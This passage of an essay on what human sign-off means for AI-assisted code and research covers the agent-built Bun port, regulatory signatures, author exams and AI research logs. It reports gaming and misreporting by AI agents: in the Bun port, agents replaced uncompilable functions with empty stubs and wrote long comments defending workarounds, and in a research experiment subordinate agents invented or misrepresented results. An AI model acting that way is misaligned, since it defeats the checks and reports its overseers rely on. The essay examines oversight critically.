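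The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is about 6,000 lines of source per hour, counting eight-hour days. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, around the clock, and the change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. Reading those at 200 lines an hour would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Sumner estimates that porting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, so a full reading would have used up most of the time saved.

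Sumner went over the agents' guide to translating each pattern, spent most of the 11 days watching their output for problems, and read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. As a rough upper limit, if he had done nothing but read 500 lines an hour, 16 hours a day, for all 11 days, he would have covered 88,000 lines, less than 9 percent of what he merged.

For the rest, Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions of the program. On one Linux system, the tests made 1,386,826 separate checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he verified by hand that the tests were running. This was sensible because earlier in the project, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they had replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins.

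At least two other instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the diff and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code gave another library a block of memory to release later, then immediately released the memory itself. The library would have kept using the released memory and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

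When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code himself. The agents that stubbed out functions had also begun writing long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner ran some commands on his own machine and pressed the merge button. He was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but "not yet confident enough to release it". The merge record would look the same if he had thought the code ready for everyone. Readers learned of his reservation from his blog post eight weeks later.

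Sumner was also approving work he had helped produce, which an approver ordinarily doesn't do. He had directed the agents throughout, and a few days in he had already decided to merge the result. He had separate Claude instances write and review the code because, as he puts it, whoever writes code wants to see it merged. By that reasoning, a second person should have made the final decision, but he doesn't describe one doing so.

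Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the port since a version released on June 17, five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in July by searching his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the version number Bun v1.4.0 when the latest release on GitHub was still v1.3.14. By the time of Sumner's post, the team had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and was continuously feeding Bun's parsers automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Sumner does not say how much of this work came before June 17.

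The port seems to have gone well. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version and introduced 19 known regressions, all since repaired. Two of the regressions suggest where more reading would have helped and where it would not.

In one case, an agent set the size of a storage block to 64, where the original used a much larger number, and left a comment that the value was a placeholder until a later phase of the work. Nobody replaced it. The maximum number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. The AI reviewers and the test suite did not catch the problem, but a person who opened the file would probably have stopped at the comment.

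The other regression came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but the Rust compiler removes both the check and the code inside it from the version users get. A person comparing the two files could easily have missed the difference, and the Rust line worked in the version developers use for testing.

### Signatures with a written meaning

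In some fields, people must record what their approval means when they sign. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on electronic signatures, 21 CFR 11.50, applies to records that FDA regulations require, such as those from drug manufacturing. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship".

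The rule doesn't apply to an AI company's codebase, but if it did, the engineer who merged the scoring script would have had to choose a word for what the sign-off meant. If the word was "review", an investigator could ask what the review consisted of, and the statement would be false if the engineer had opened nothing. But the rule doesn't define these words, so the engineer could choose "approval" and be no more committed than without the rule.

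Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for safety studies such as animal toxicity tests, splits the sign-off into two signatures. The FDA adopted its version in 1978, after inspectors found serious problems in some testing laboratories' data. A study director has overall responsibility for the study and signs the final report. In the version from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which many countries follow, this signature indicates that the director accepts responsibility for the validity of the data.

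A quality assurance unit, whose staff must be independent of the people running the study, signs a separate statement. The statement gives the dates when the unit inspected the study and when it reported its findings to management and the study director. The OECD version also lists which phases the unit inspected. For example, it might show that an inspector watched the dosing on March 3 but list no inspection of the tissue analysis. The inspectors do not claim to have repeated the study, and the director remains responsible for it.

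The report on the sabotage monitor could have carried two signatures of this kind. The lead researcher would sign for the 77.5 percent figure. Someone outside the team would state that they inspected the design of the sabotage tasks on one date and a sample of transcripts on another. The officer could then see that the list of inspections didn't include the scoring code and ask someone to look at it. Quality assurance staff also have to check that the final report reflects the raw data. Here, they would have found that the percentage was calculated from 80 runs when the data contained 100.

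The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has the most detailed vocabulary for code. Contributors send in patches, and people add lines to each patch that record their part in it. The best-known line, "Signed-off-by", does not mean what an outsider would expect. It certifies that the person has the right to submit the code under the project's license. The kernel's developers introduced it in 2004, during a legal dispute over where some of the code had come from. Maintainers who pass a patch along add their own, so a patch can collect several of these lines without anyone having claimed that it works. The project uses other lines for that:

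| Line on the patch | What it records |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | The person has the right to submit the code or pass it on |
| Reviewed-by | The person carried out a technical review and knows of no problem that should keep the patch out |
| Tested-by | The person tested the patch successfully in some environment |
| Acked-by | The person accepts the patch, or the part of it that concerns them |
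| Assisted-by | An AI tool helped to write the patch; the line names the tool and the model version |

Under the written terms of "Reviewed-by", reviewers state that they believe the patch is sound but do not guarantee that it will work in any given situation.

The kernel's documentation on coding assistants forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the origin of code. The human who submits the patch is responsible for reviewing all its AI-generated code, for complying with the license, and for the contribution as a whole. "Responsible for reviewing" is as vague here as in ICMJE's rules for authors, but the documentation specifies "all" the AI-generated code, which Anthropic's two publications don't.

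In the kernel's terms, Sumner could have put "Tested-by" on the Bun port without hesitation, at least for the six platforms. "Reviewed-by" would have been harder to justify, because he had read only a small fraction of the million lines. He could have used it for the files he had compared with the original himself, if he had kept a list of them.

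## The view that signing means having read and understood

A programmer who adds "Reviewed-by" to a Linux patch claims to have examined it. On one view of authorship, everyone who signs a piece of research similarly claims to have read it, to understand it and to be able to defend it, whatever the wording of the form.

### Testimony and grounds

The argument for this view is based on treating a signature as testimony, since readers take the authors' word for what happened and what it means. People need grounds to give their word properly, and philosophers disagree about which grounds are enough. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright 2021) surveys the main proposals. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. Others ask for less, such as reasonable grounds for belief (Jennifer Lackey) or sincere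 belief (Kent Bach). Mikkel Gerken, writing about scientists who discuss ongoing research with collaborators, says they should be justified in their claims and able to explain the justification to anyone who asks, which a person who has not read a claim can't do.

One objection, suggested by Hardwig's work on trust, is that a signer who hasn't read the work may still have good second-hand reasons to believe it, because they trust whoever produced it. The best answer is that readers learn more from the signature of someone who has read and understood the work. Suppose a scientist signs a Kosmos report without reading it because independent scientists found about 79 percent of a sample of the system's statements accurate. A reader can look up the same figure and trust the report to the same degree, so they learn nothing new from the signature about whether the report is right. If the scientist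 has followed the report's argument and found it sound, the reader learns something they couldn't learn from the general figure.

On this view, authors should publish no more than they can defend. A scientist who can fully understand only five AI-assisted papers a year should sign no more than five, even if the system could write 50.

### What editors ask of authors

Several journal editors came close to this view in August 2026, on a panel at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a statistics conference. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) is an edited account of the discussion. The panelists, who were not speaking officially for their journals, kept returning to whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it, had made an identifiable contribution of their own, and could answer for every claim.

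Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, compared AI to a research assistant whose output the researcher must understand. He had seen postdoctoral researchers bring back plausible material from an AI and then fail to explain it when questioned. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, had similar experiences with doctoral students who used the tools proficiently. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, compared AI to a calculator instead. She said children learn mathematics before they rely on one because they have to notice when an answer makes no sense. In her course, she tests students with oral examinations, debates and direct questioning.

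The editors differed on how much of the thinking authors may leave to AI. Wang had reservations about using AI to generate research ideas or whole papers. Jun Yan, who co-edits the *Journal of Data Science*, would let authors use AI for help with ideas, code and proofs, because in his experience a human still leads the exchange. His co-editor would restrict its use for generating ideas. Minge Xie, who co-edits the *New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science*, thought journals could not reliably police AI use. He thought they should judge papers on their merits, provided authors are open about using AI and the intellectual work remains theirs.

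Xie's policy is easier to run, but it gives editors little evidence that authors understand their work. He described a submission whose author had disclosed that AI generated the design and simulation. It looked complete, but he could tell from the manuscript that it lacked depth. If the simulation had been excellent, the manuscript would not have shown whether its author could explain it.

An audience member suggested that authors discuss and defend their papers in public. Hswen and Albert found the idea promising, but Mark Glickman, who chaired the panel, worried about researchers who are less confident speakers. A written exam would avoid some of that problem.

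### An exam on one's own paper

Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, built and tried out such an exam. They wanted to measure what they call capacity to verify: the knowledge and reasoning an author needs to critically assess their own contributions to a paper. An author uploads the paper and a statement of what they contributed. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes questions and a marking scheme, and the software marks the answers. The questions come in four families:

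| Family | Task | Example | Mean score, own paper | Mean score, unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error (multiple choice) | Pick the version of a claim that matches the paper | Which of four ethical-concern scales had a reliability score of 0.82? | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Unstated rationale | Justify a choice that the paper does not explain | Why show the scenarios in a partly fixed order instead of randomizing all six? | 36.8 | 14.5 |
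| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper takes for granted | What does the Mann-Whitney test do, and why does it matter here? | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Failure mode | Name a realistic condition in which the finding would weaken, and say why | When might students stop preferring the system's hints to a teacher's help? | 34.5 | 5.7 |

Thirty-one researchers, most of them doctoral students, each took two exams, one on a paper of their own and one on an unfamiliar paper that the research team had picked. Each exam had eight questions, two from each family. Participants had 15 minutes and could search the paper while they answered. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones.

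Payan and colleagues measure how well the scores separate the two groups with a statistic called the AUC, which was 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen own-paper exam has about a 90 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper exam. Guessing would give 50 percent. The multiple-choice questions separated the groups poorly, with an AUC of only 0.595, because people could search the paper for the answers. Excluding these questions raises the overall AUC to 0.934.

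A conference would also have to choose a pass mark. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20 percent, so at a conference with 10,000 genuine authors, about 2,000 would fail the exam. They therefore advise against treating a failed exam as proof that somebody broke a rule.

About half the participants received an unfamiliar paper from their own field. If the exam measured only general expertise, this group should have scored clearly higher than the others. Their scores were somewhat higher, but a gap at least that large would occur about 44 percent of the time if field made no difference (p = 0.437). Payan and colleagues conclude that the exam is more than a "field detector".

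That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it compares only 16 people with 15. Participants who knew the field did tend to score higher. The researchers point out that their sample was large enough to detect the difference between participants' own papers and unfamiliar ones. But that difference was large, and it was much easier to detect because every participant took both exams.

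Preparation time matters more for judging AI-assisted authors. Participants received the unfamiliar paper a day ahead, but 19 of the 31 spent five minutes or less on it, including nine who reported not preparing. One had an AI walk them through the paper and scored 1.3, against 51 on their own paper. Another spent five minutes on a paper close to their research and scored 50.6, against 53.1 on their own. Nobody prepared for longer than an hour. The exam can therefore distinguish most authors from people who have barely seen a paper, but it may not work as well on someone who has spent a week studying a paper that an AI wrote, which is the kind of author journals would most need to test.

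Most participants liked the idea, but many complained about the grading. Twenty-three were unsure how much detail the grader expected, and 16 disagreed with some of its marks. One, who had lost points for explaining something they had devised, said, "I made this up myself". Some low scores were probably deserved. A doctoral student who scored zero on the background questions about their own paper admitted not fully understanding its statistics, which a mentor had initially helped with.

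Even a perfectly marked exam would show only that a person is able to verify a paper. As Payan and colleagues acknowledge, checking requires that ability, but having it does not show that the person checked anything or that the work is correct. In the sabotage monitor example, the lead researcher might be able to explain why a timeout should count as a miss and when the monitor would fail. They would pass the exam, but the 77.5 percent would still be wrong because they had never opened the scoring script. arXiv's one-year ban does target the failure to check, but only when that failure leaves traces.

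### Two papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a signer can catch by reading a paper on a subject they know well. In the experiment, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central research questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and time on specialized processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

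One question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agents tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". He also noticed that the agents' alternative method beat established ones only on artificial data. They had not made the comparison on real data, where the method's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. He thought much of the rest repeated earlier work.

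The other question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. David Africa, one of the original authors, found the methodological choices "bizarre". The expert criticisms included that the traits looked hand-picked, that the training set was small and had little justification, and that a measure might be circular.

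A reader without the experts' knowledge could have caught several of these faults. The agents had access to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, and it raised many of the same points. It noted, for example, that six failed statistics do not establish that no signal exists. That is mostly logic, so a careful scientist from a neighboring field could probably have seen it too. But a reader has to know or look up earlier work to recognize that a result repeats it.

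Judging which faults were fatal was harder. The AI reviews listed serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When the criticism was fundamental, the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A signer without expert judgment could have read every word, asked for the same caveats and approved a bad paper.

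The experts had developed their judgment by working on the same questions for months. A signer who uses AI to skip those months of work may never learn to judge the result.

Reading the finished paper has limits even for an expert. Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and code and found five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent caught all five before the final draft. If it had missed one, a reviewer with only the manuscript might have had no way to notice.

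The experiment covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. A second run on the tabular question, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems, and the team plans to test newer models. Better systems may stop making such obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones would then be harder to find by reading.

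### Reading speed as a limit

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each review took experts days. Suppose a review takes three days, and a laboratory runs 20 projects of this kind at once. After six days it has 20 papers, and one expert would need 60 working days, or 12 weeks, to review them. On this view, the laboratory should publish the papers its people can read and understand and hold back the rest.

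People who hold this view accept that limit, and some would welcome it. Chesterman and Loy warn that AI lets institutions produce more than their peers can vet, interpret or even read, so a limit on authors would also help readers. One participant in the greCAPTCHA study said that a half-hour exam would put them off a conference unless they were really invested in it, and that this might be good because conferences get too many submissions. At the editors' panel, Yan lightheartedly suggested publication quotas, but he pointed out that researchers who had used up their quota could team up with colleagues who had not.

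Some of the results held back under this view will be true and useful, but a laboratory could still release them unsigned. Wang mentioned AiraXiv, a preprint platform that openly welcomes AI-generated papers, as a possible model for an experiment. Readers there could treat an unsigned paper as a lead to follow up, knowing that no person claimed to understand it.

### When nobody understands one part

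Divided expertise is a more serious problem. If signing meant understanding the whole work, none of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could have signed. The usual reply is that authors need to understand only their own part. Payan and colleagues applied this in their exam by basing the questions on each author's contribution statement, but three participants still got questions that only a co-author could answer. One said they should ask the co-author "why he did it this way". The researchers suggest letting people decline a limited number of questions about parts they did not work on.

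This is a good solution if, between them, the authors understand the whole paper. But a paper could have two authors, a biologist who ran the experiments and a statistician who analyzed them, and include a simulation that an AI designed and wrote. Each author could pass an exam on their own part and decline the questions about the simulation. Both would then qualify as authors, even though nobody understands the simulation. If a human programmer had written it, the biologist could at least have asked the programmer why it works as it does, and an examiner could have tested the answer.

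Chesterman and Loy regard the larger question behind the rules on AI authorship as whether any human understands how a claim came about well enough to lend it credibility. A journal could insist on this understanding by requiring a named person to take responsibility for every part of a paper, including those the AI produced. The statistician would then study the simulation until they could defend it. Signing would again mean having read and understood the paper, but reading speed would also limit the authors again on the part they had given to the AI to save time.

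### Publishing what one does not believe

Dang and Bright challenge the assumption that authors need the usual grounds for their conclusions. They argue that a scientist may properly publish a conclusion even if it is false, the total evidence does not support it, and the scientist does not believe it.

Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912, he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of paired particles, one positive and one negative. He knew that a rival theory, which treated the rays as pulses in the ether, was widely accepted and had better support overall. In a private letter he called his own theory the best model available and said he had "no right to claim more". The theory was wrong, but it provoked a lot of useful research. Bragg had been working with higher-energy X-rays than his critic Charles Barkla, and the conflict between their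 results helped physicists discover that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced.

Dang and Bright think such cases are normal. Science advances when people pursue rival ideas, and most of those ideas turn out to be false. A researcher who knows how often findings in the field fail should have doubts about their own. If journals required belief, they would exclude researchers with a realistic view of their field and admit overconfident ones.

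Dang and Bright's argument covers only what scientists tell one another, and they hold advice to policymakers to a different standard. That distinction is hard to maintain when anyone can read a preprint the day it appears. Still, they are right that signing a research paper should not have to mean that the author is sure of its conclusion.

The best reply comes from the standard they propose instead. Under it, authors must gather evidence in the "methodologically proper way", take account of the literature their field expects them to know, and reach a conclusion that this evidence would justify if it were all the evidence there was. Bragg could plausibly meet that standard. He had experimental results, knew the rival theory, and debated Barkla in a long series of letters to *Nature*. He did not fully believe his theory, but he understood it and could defend it. Somebody who signs an unread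 AI paper may neither believe nor understand it. They can't even vouch for the cautious claim that their data point to the conclusion, because they don't know what the AI did with the data.

A defender of the view can therefore require signers to understand a paper without requiring them to believe its conclusion. Signers would still need grounds for their account of what the study did and found, which would rule out signing an unread paper if those grounds have to come from reading. But Dang and Bright are concerned with how researchers gather evidence, and they do not say that an author must have inspected all of it. A scientist could use the system's track record and the laboratory's procedures to argue that the AI had gathered its evidence properly.

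## The view that signing means the process was sound

A scientist who signs an AI-assisted paper without reading all the work behind it may still know which system did the work, how often that system makes mistakes, and what checks the output went through. On the process view, a signature should convey this knowledge. The signer claims that a tested method produced and checked the work, and that somebody had the authority to stop the work if something went wrong.

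The view is most attractive when there is far too much to inspect. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. A researcher who needed a day to read each paper would take 20 working weeks to read them all, and by then the system could have written well over a thousand more. If the researcher instead spent those 20 weeks testing the system on problems with known answers, they could tell readers something about every paper it wrote afterwards.

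Defenders of the reading view reply that readers can look up a system's track record. But a track record describes the system in general. Someone who oversees the process can tell readers whether a particular run used the tested version, whether the data were of a kind the system can handle, and whether a person overrode a failed check, none of which readers can look up.

Reading items one at a time, even carefully, can also miss errors that are obvious in bulk. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate manufacturing problems by risk, and its quality staff approved each rating. Every rating looked plausible, but when the company compared a few months of ratings, it noticed that problems at one packaging site were always rated medium or low.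 Some should have been rated high, but the tool had learned from a site that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile".

### Test results that nobody looks at

Clinical laboratories already release results on this basis. An analyzer measures a blood sample and sends the result to the laboratory's information system, which checks it against a set of rules. If the result passes, the system sends it straight to the patient's record. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) calls this autoverification and defines it as accepting or rejecting results for automatic delivery using predetermined criteria.

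Each laboratory sets its own criteria. CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* provides a framework for designing, validating and customizing rules to suit the laboratory's patients. For example, a hospital with a large cancer ward might accept low blood counts that would be alarming in a family doctor's patients. The laboratory's medical director usually has to approve the tests and instruments before automatic release begins.

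*Design and evaluation of a LIS based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, an article about blood-clotting tests, lists the main kinds of rule. The examples below are illustrative and come from a range of tests:

| Rule | Example of a result held for a person |
|---|---|
| Quality control | Any result from an analyzer that has just misread a control sample of known concentration |
| Instrument flag | A result that the analyzer marked as doubtful because the sample had clotted |
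| Range limit | A value beyond what the analyzer can measure reliably |
| Critical value | A potassium level high enough to endanger the patient |
| Delta check (comparison with the patient's earlier results) | A hemoglobin level that has halved since yesterday, because of bleeding or a mislabeled tube |
| Logical rule | Two results that cannot both be right, such as a part that is larger than the whole |

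The laboratory tests the rules before relying on them. Clinisys' *How to use autoverification in the laboratory to improve efficiency*, a guide from a software vendor, recommends trying the rules on made-up patients first, then turning them on in the live system for one test only while staff continue to review what goes out. It also recommends monitoring closely until enough results have gone through correctly, and verifying the rules again every year. CLSI's *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* also covers both initial testing and support after launch. CLSI reaffirmed that guideline without changes in June 2025.

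Testing the rules by hand is laborious, and *Development and implementation of an LIS based validation system for autoverification* warns that staff doing it are prone to inertia and errors of judgment. The paper describes software that automates much of the testing. Testing software with software is less circular than it sounds, because a person can decide in advance what the rules should do with each made-up result.

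The share of results released automatically varies with the rules and the patients. Clinisys points readers to a step-by-step process for reaching a target of 95 percent. At that rate, a laboratory with 10,000 results a day would hold 500 for a person to review. At a minute each, those would take one person a little over eight hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 21 people a full eight-hour shift. A high share doesn't prove the rules are good, because a laboratory could raise it by widening the acceptable ranges.

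A normal sodium result can therefore reach a doctor without anyone in the laboratory having seen it. The medical director has vouched for the rules that released it, and so only indirectly for the number itself. Those rules would probably have held the result if it had contained an error of a kind they cover. But if a nurse swapped the tubes of two healthy new patients, both sets of results could pass every rule.

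### Certifying a batch of medicine

In the European Union, a company cannot sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person (QP), someone with legally prescribed qualifications, has personally signed to certify it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) explains what the QP has to do. Its legal basis is changing. Veterinary medicines were due to move to separate but aligned rules in July 2026, and new legislation on human medicines will apply from 2028 (Neary, 2026, *General Regulatory Update*).

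Suppose a company buys paracetamol from a factory in India, has it pressed into tablets in Spain, and packs the tablets in Ireland. A QP in Spain signs a confirmation that the Spanish site followed good manufacturing practice and its written agreement with the company, and takes responsibility for those steps. The QP in Ireland then certifies the finished batch and can rely on the Spanish confirmation, but all parties must have formally agreed who is responsible for what, including who judges the effect of anything that went wrong.

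Before certifying, the QP in Ireland must personally ensure three things:

1. the manufacturing license permits the certification;
2. the company has met any additional duties under national law;
3. a register or equivalent document records the certification.

None of these requires the QP to look at a tablet or a test result. The QP is also responsible for another 21 points, but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside parties. For the paracetamol, this work includes checking that the ingredients came from approved sources, that auditors have inspected the Indian factory and their reports are available, that the finished tablets meet their specification, and that the records are complete. The QP must have continuing assurance that this reliance on others is "well founded".

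An earlier version of *Annex 16* explained that, in an industrial setting, one QP usually cannot be closely involved with every stage of manufacture. QPs still need detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility, and should be able to prove that they have kept up their training. They have to understand how the tablets are made and tested, which they can learn once and apply to many batches.

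The QP also has the power to stop a batch. Until certification, the tablets must stay at the site or travel under quarantine, with physical or electronic safeguards that keep them out of saleable stock. The company may be losing money every day, but it cannot sell them without the signature.

The rules don't rely entirely on the manufacturer's own tests, either. If the finished tablets came from outside the EU, the QP would normally have to make sure each batch was fully analyzed in a member state, unless the EU had an agreement with the exporting country. The company can take the samples at the foreign factory, but then it must also analyze random samples taken after importation.

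The standard certificate states that all manufacturing stages were "in full compliance" with the EU's requirements. Yet a QP may certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation from the approved process if the product meets its specifications and someone has investigated the deviation, corrected its cause, and judged its impact negligible in a risk assessment. Because the certificate has no line for deviations, somebody who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the batch went perfectly or the QP made a judgment call, although an inspector can ask for the records.

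### Applying the model to AI research

The medical director and the QP can vouch for things they haven't inspected because they oversee stable processes whose usual failures they know. They also have independent tests of the output and records that an investigator can reopen. AI research systems meet some of these conditions better than others.

Stability is a problem because a track record applies to only one version of a system. Suppose a laboratory checks 300 randomly chosen claims from an AI system and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the laboratory can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. If each claim takes half an hour to check, the test takes 150 hours. If the laboratory changes models every three months and repeats the test each time, one person spends almost 30 percent of their working time on it.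 The laboratory may be able to spare that time, but few research systems would pass. Kosmos's accuracy is 79.4 percent, so its chance of getting even 20 claims right in a row is about 1 percent.

European drug regulators have proposed stricter rules for AI in drug manufacturing. The European Commission and the international inspectors' group PIC/S put the draft, *Annex 22*, out for consultation in July 2025. For applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, companies could use only models that do not learn during operation and always give the same output for the same input. This would exclude language models. After any change to a permitted model or the process around it, the company would have to consider retesting the model and justify any decision not to.

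A process signature probably doesn't need identical outputs. Tablets from a good factory vary slightly, and a QP can certify them because the variation stays within limits. An AI system whose answers differ from run to run could likewise have a steady error rate, which a laboratory can measure if it keeps using the same version.

The regulators may reach a similar view. The European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page on its workshop of June 30 and July 1, 2026, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts how safeguards could remain effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari wrote about it.

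The condition that failures be familiar is harder to meet. A clinical laboratory can compare a sodium result with a normal range, but a new scientific finding has no such range. Kong and colleagues describe generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, and ideas that look promising until somebody implements them. A research laboratory could write rules for failures it has seen before, such as invented references or numbers that don't match the data, but it would still have no list of the ways a new kind of experiment can go wrong.

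Autoverification also fits research awkwardly because it releases ordinary results and holds unusual ones for a person, while unusual results are often the reason for doing research. A research laboratory that copied the system could let routine analyses and replications through and send every surprising claim to an expert. This seems sensible and would spare the expert a lot of reading, but it would not catch errors that produce ordinary-looking results. In the sabotage monitor example, a catch rate of 77.5 percent would not have triggered a rule to hold the result.

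Whether testing is independent depends partly on who does the checking. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and a reviewer catches 80 of them. A second reviewer with the same success rate but unrelated mistakes would catch 16 of the remaining 20. If both reviewers are copies of the same model and overlook the same things, the second could catch none. Kong and colleagues warn that automated reviews can be coherent but lenient or open to manipulation. A second copy can still help, as on the Bun port, where Claude reviewers caught real bugs that other Claude instances had written. But a signer who reports that two AI reviewers approved a paper should say whether they were different models, and preferably how often they miss the same planted errors.

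To keep testing independent, the draft Annex 22 would require companies to keep test data away from the people who develop a model, restrict access to the data, and log who opens it. If a company could not separate the staff completely, anyone who might have seen the test data could work on the model only alongside a colleague who had not. An AI research laboratory could adopt the same rules for a set of problems with known answers, if it also kept them out of the training data. Mathematicians have a stronger option in formal proof, where a program independent of the model checks every step.

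A company can do less of this testing if a person makes the final decision with the model's help, but under the draft it should then monitor that person's performance and keep records. In critical cases, this could mean reviewing every output. For a research laboratory, that would bring back the workload that made the process view attractive. The view therefore can't justify signing untested output just because there is too much of it to read.

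### What a record of AI research would contain

AI systems could most easily meet the condition on records, because software can log its own work as it goes. Physicists and astronomers in Germany have called for researchers to keep such logs. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger et al., 2025) reports on a workshop for scientists who study the universe and matter (ErUM is the German abbreviation). It counts the prompts, configurations and discussions behind an AI's output as part of the research output, so researchers must manage them as they manage data. According to the report, publications should also document all the software used, with its full configuration.

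The group holds that researchers must still understand their work well enough to verify results, whatever records they keep, and that whoever uses an AI is responsible for checking its output. It also warns that delegating too much could erode the skills scientists need for this checking. A process signer without those skills would be unqualified, like a QP who had never learned how tablets are made.

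Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, propose a standard package for these records. They build on the idea of a research object, a bundle that holds the data, software and workflow behind a result along with the paper. Their version for AI would contain at least:

- the model's name and version;
- its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary;
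- the prompts and logs of the interaction;
- the outputs;
- a trace of human edits that separates the AI's text from the authors' final decisions.

For AI agents, the package would also describe how the system coordinates them and what each one did.

Binkyte and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a literature review. A person reads the papers and writes structured notes on each one's strengths, limitations and relevance. The model groups the papers by theme, then drafts a text using only those notes. It is instructed not to invent citations and to flag any claim the notes don't support for a human to check. It also produces a checklist that links claims to papers. The authors then verify the draft, and the software stores the settings and a cryptographic hash of each prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes.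 An auditor who later receives the original prompts and responses can therefore confirm that they match, even if the authors never published them.

The hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but authors who edited a log before hashing it would still get a match. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that people could alter logs after the fact, and call for secure storage. Sending each hash to an outside repository as the work happens would make such tampering harder, but it wouldn't reveal a conversation that the authors had on another account and never logged.

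Their sample record also includes a familiar declaration: "All interpretations, claims, and references were verified by the authors." The edit trace provides some evidence for this because it shows which sentences the authors changed. For the sentences they left unchanged, it provides no more evidence of verification than a merge record would.

### When the record is itself too long

A complete record of an AI's work could be much longer than the paper it supports. FARS used 11.4 billion tokens (fragments of text, each about three quarters of an English word) to produce its 100 papers, or 114 million per paper. At 250 words a minute, reading 114 million tokens would take 5,700 hours. Much of that text is probably the same material processed repeatedly, but even if only one hundredth were distinct, the log for one paper would take 57 hours to read. Publishing the log could leave readers with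 material that no one in the laboratory had read.

Binkyte and colleagues propose giving different people different amounts of detail. Everyone would see a short inspection card listing the model, settings, intended use, human oversight and limitations. A reviewer might also receive hashes of the files, and a trusted auditor could open redacted logs. The researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers find this useful, and their demonstration covers only the related-work section of a paper.

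The answer has some merit, because records can be useful even if nobody reads them in full. When patients report a problem with a medicine, investigators check the records of the batch it came from. Similarly, somebody who doubted the 77.5 percent figure could search the logs for test runs missing from the final table, and would find the 20 timeouts in minutes. For this to work, the signer has to make sure that the logs exist and are complete, but doesn't have to have read them.

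However, somebody has to become suspicious before anyone opens the log. A bad batch of tablets may make people ill, but a false claim in a paper that few people use may never raise suspicion. A laboratory that relies on records therefore also needs to inspect some of them when nothing seems wrong, much as drug companies test random samples of imported medicine.

Shortening the record can also remove information readers need. To keep the work manageable, Binkyte and colleagues would record interactions that materially influence the reported results and let researchers omit exploratory ones. In a Kosmos run, that could exclude the analyses that led nowhere. The card could at least state how many analyses the system ran and how many the paper reports. Software can count them, and a reader who learned that the paper reported one correlation out of 200 would know to treat it with caution.

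## The view that signing means stated checks were made

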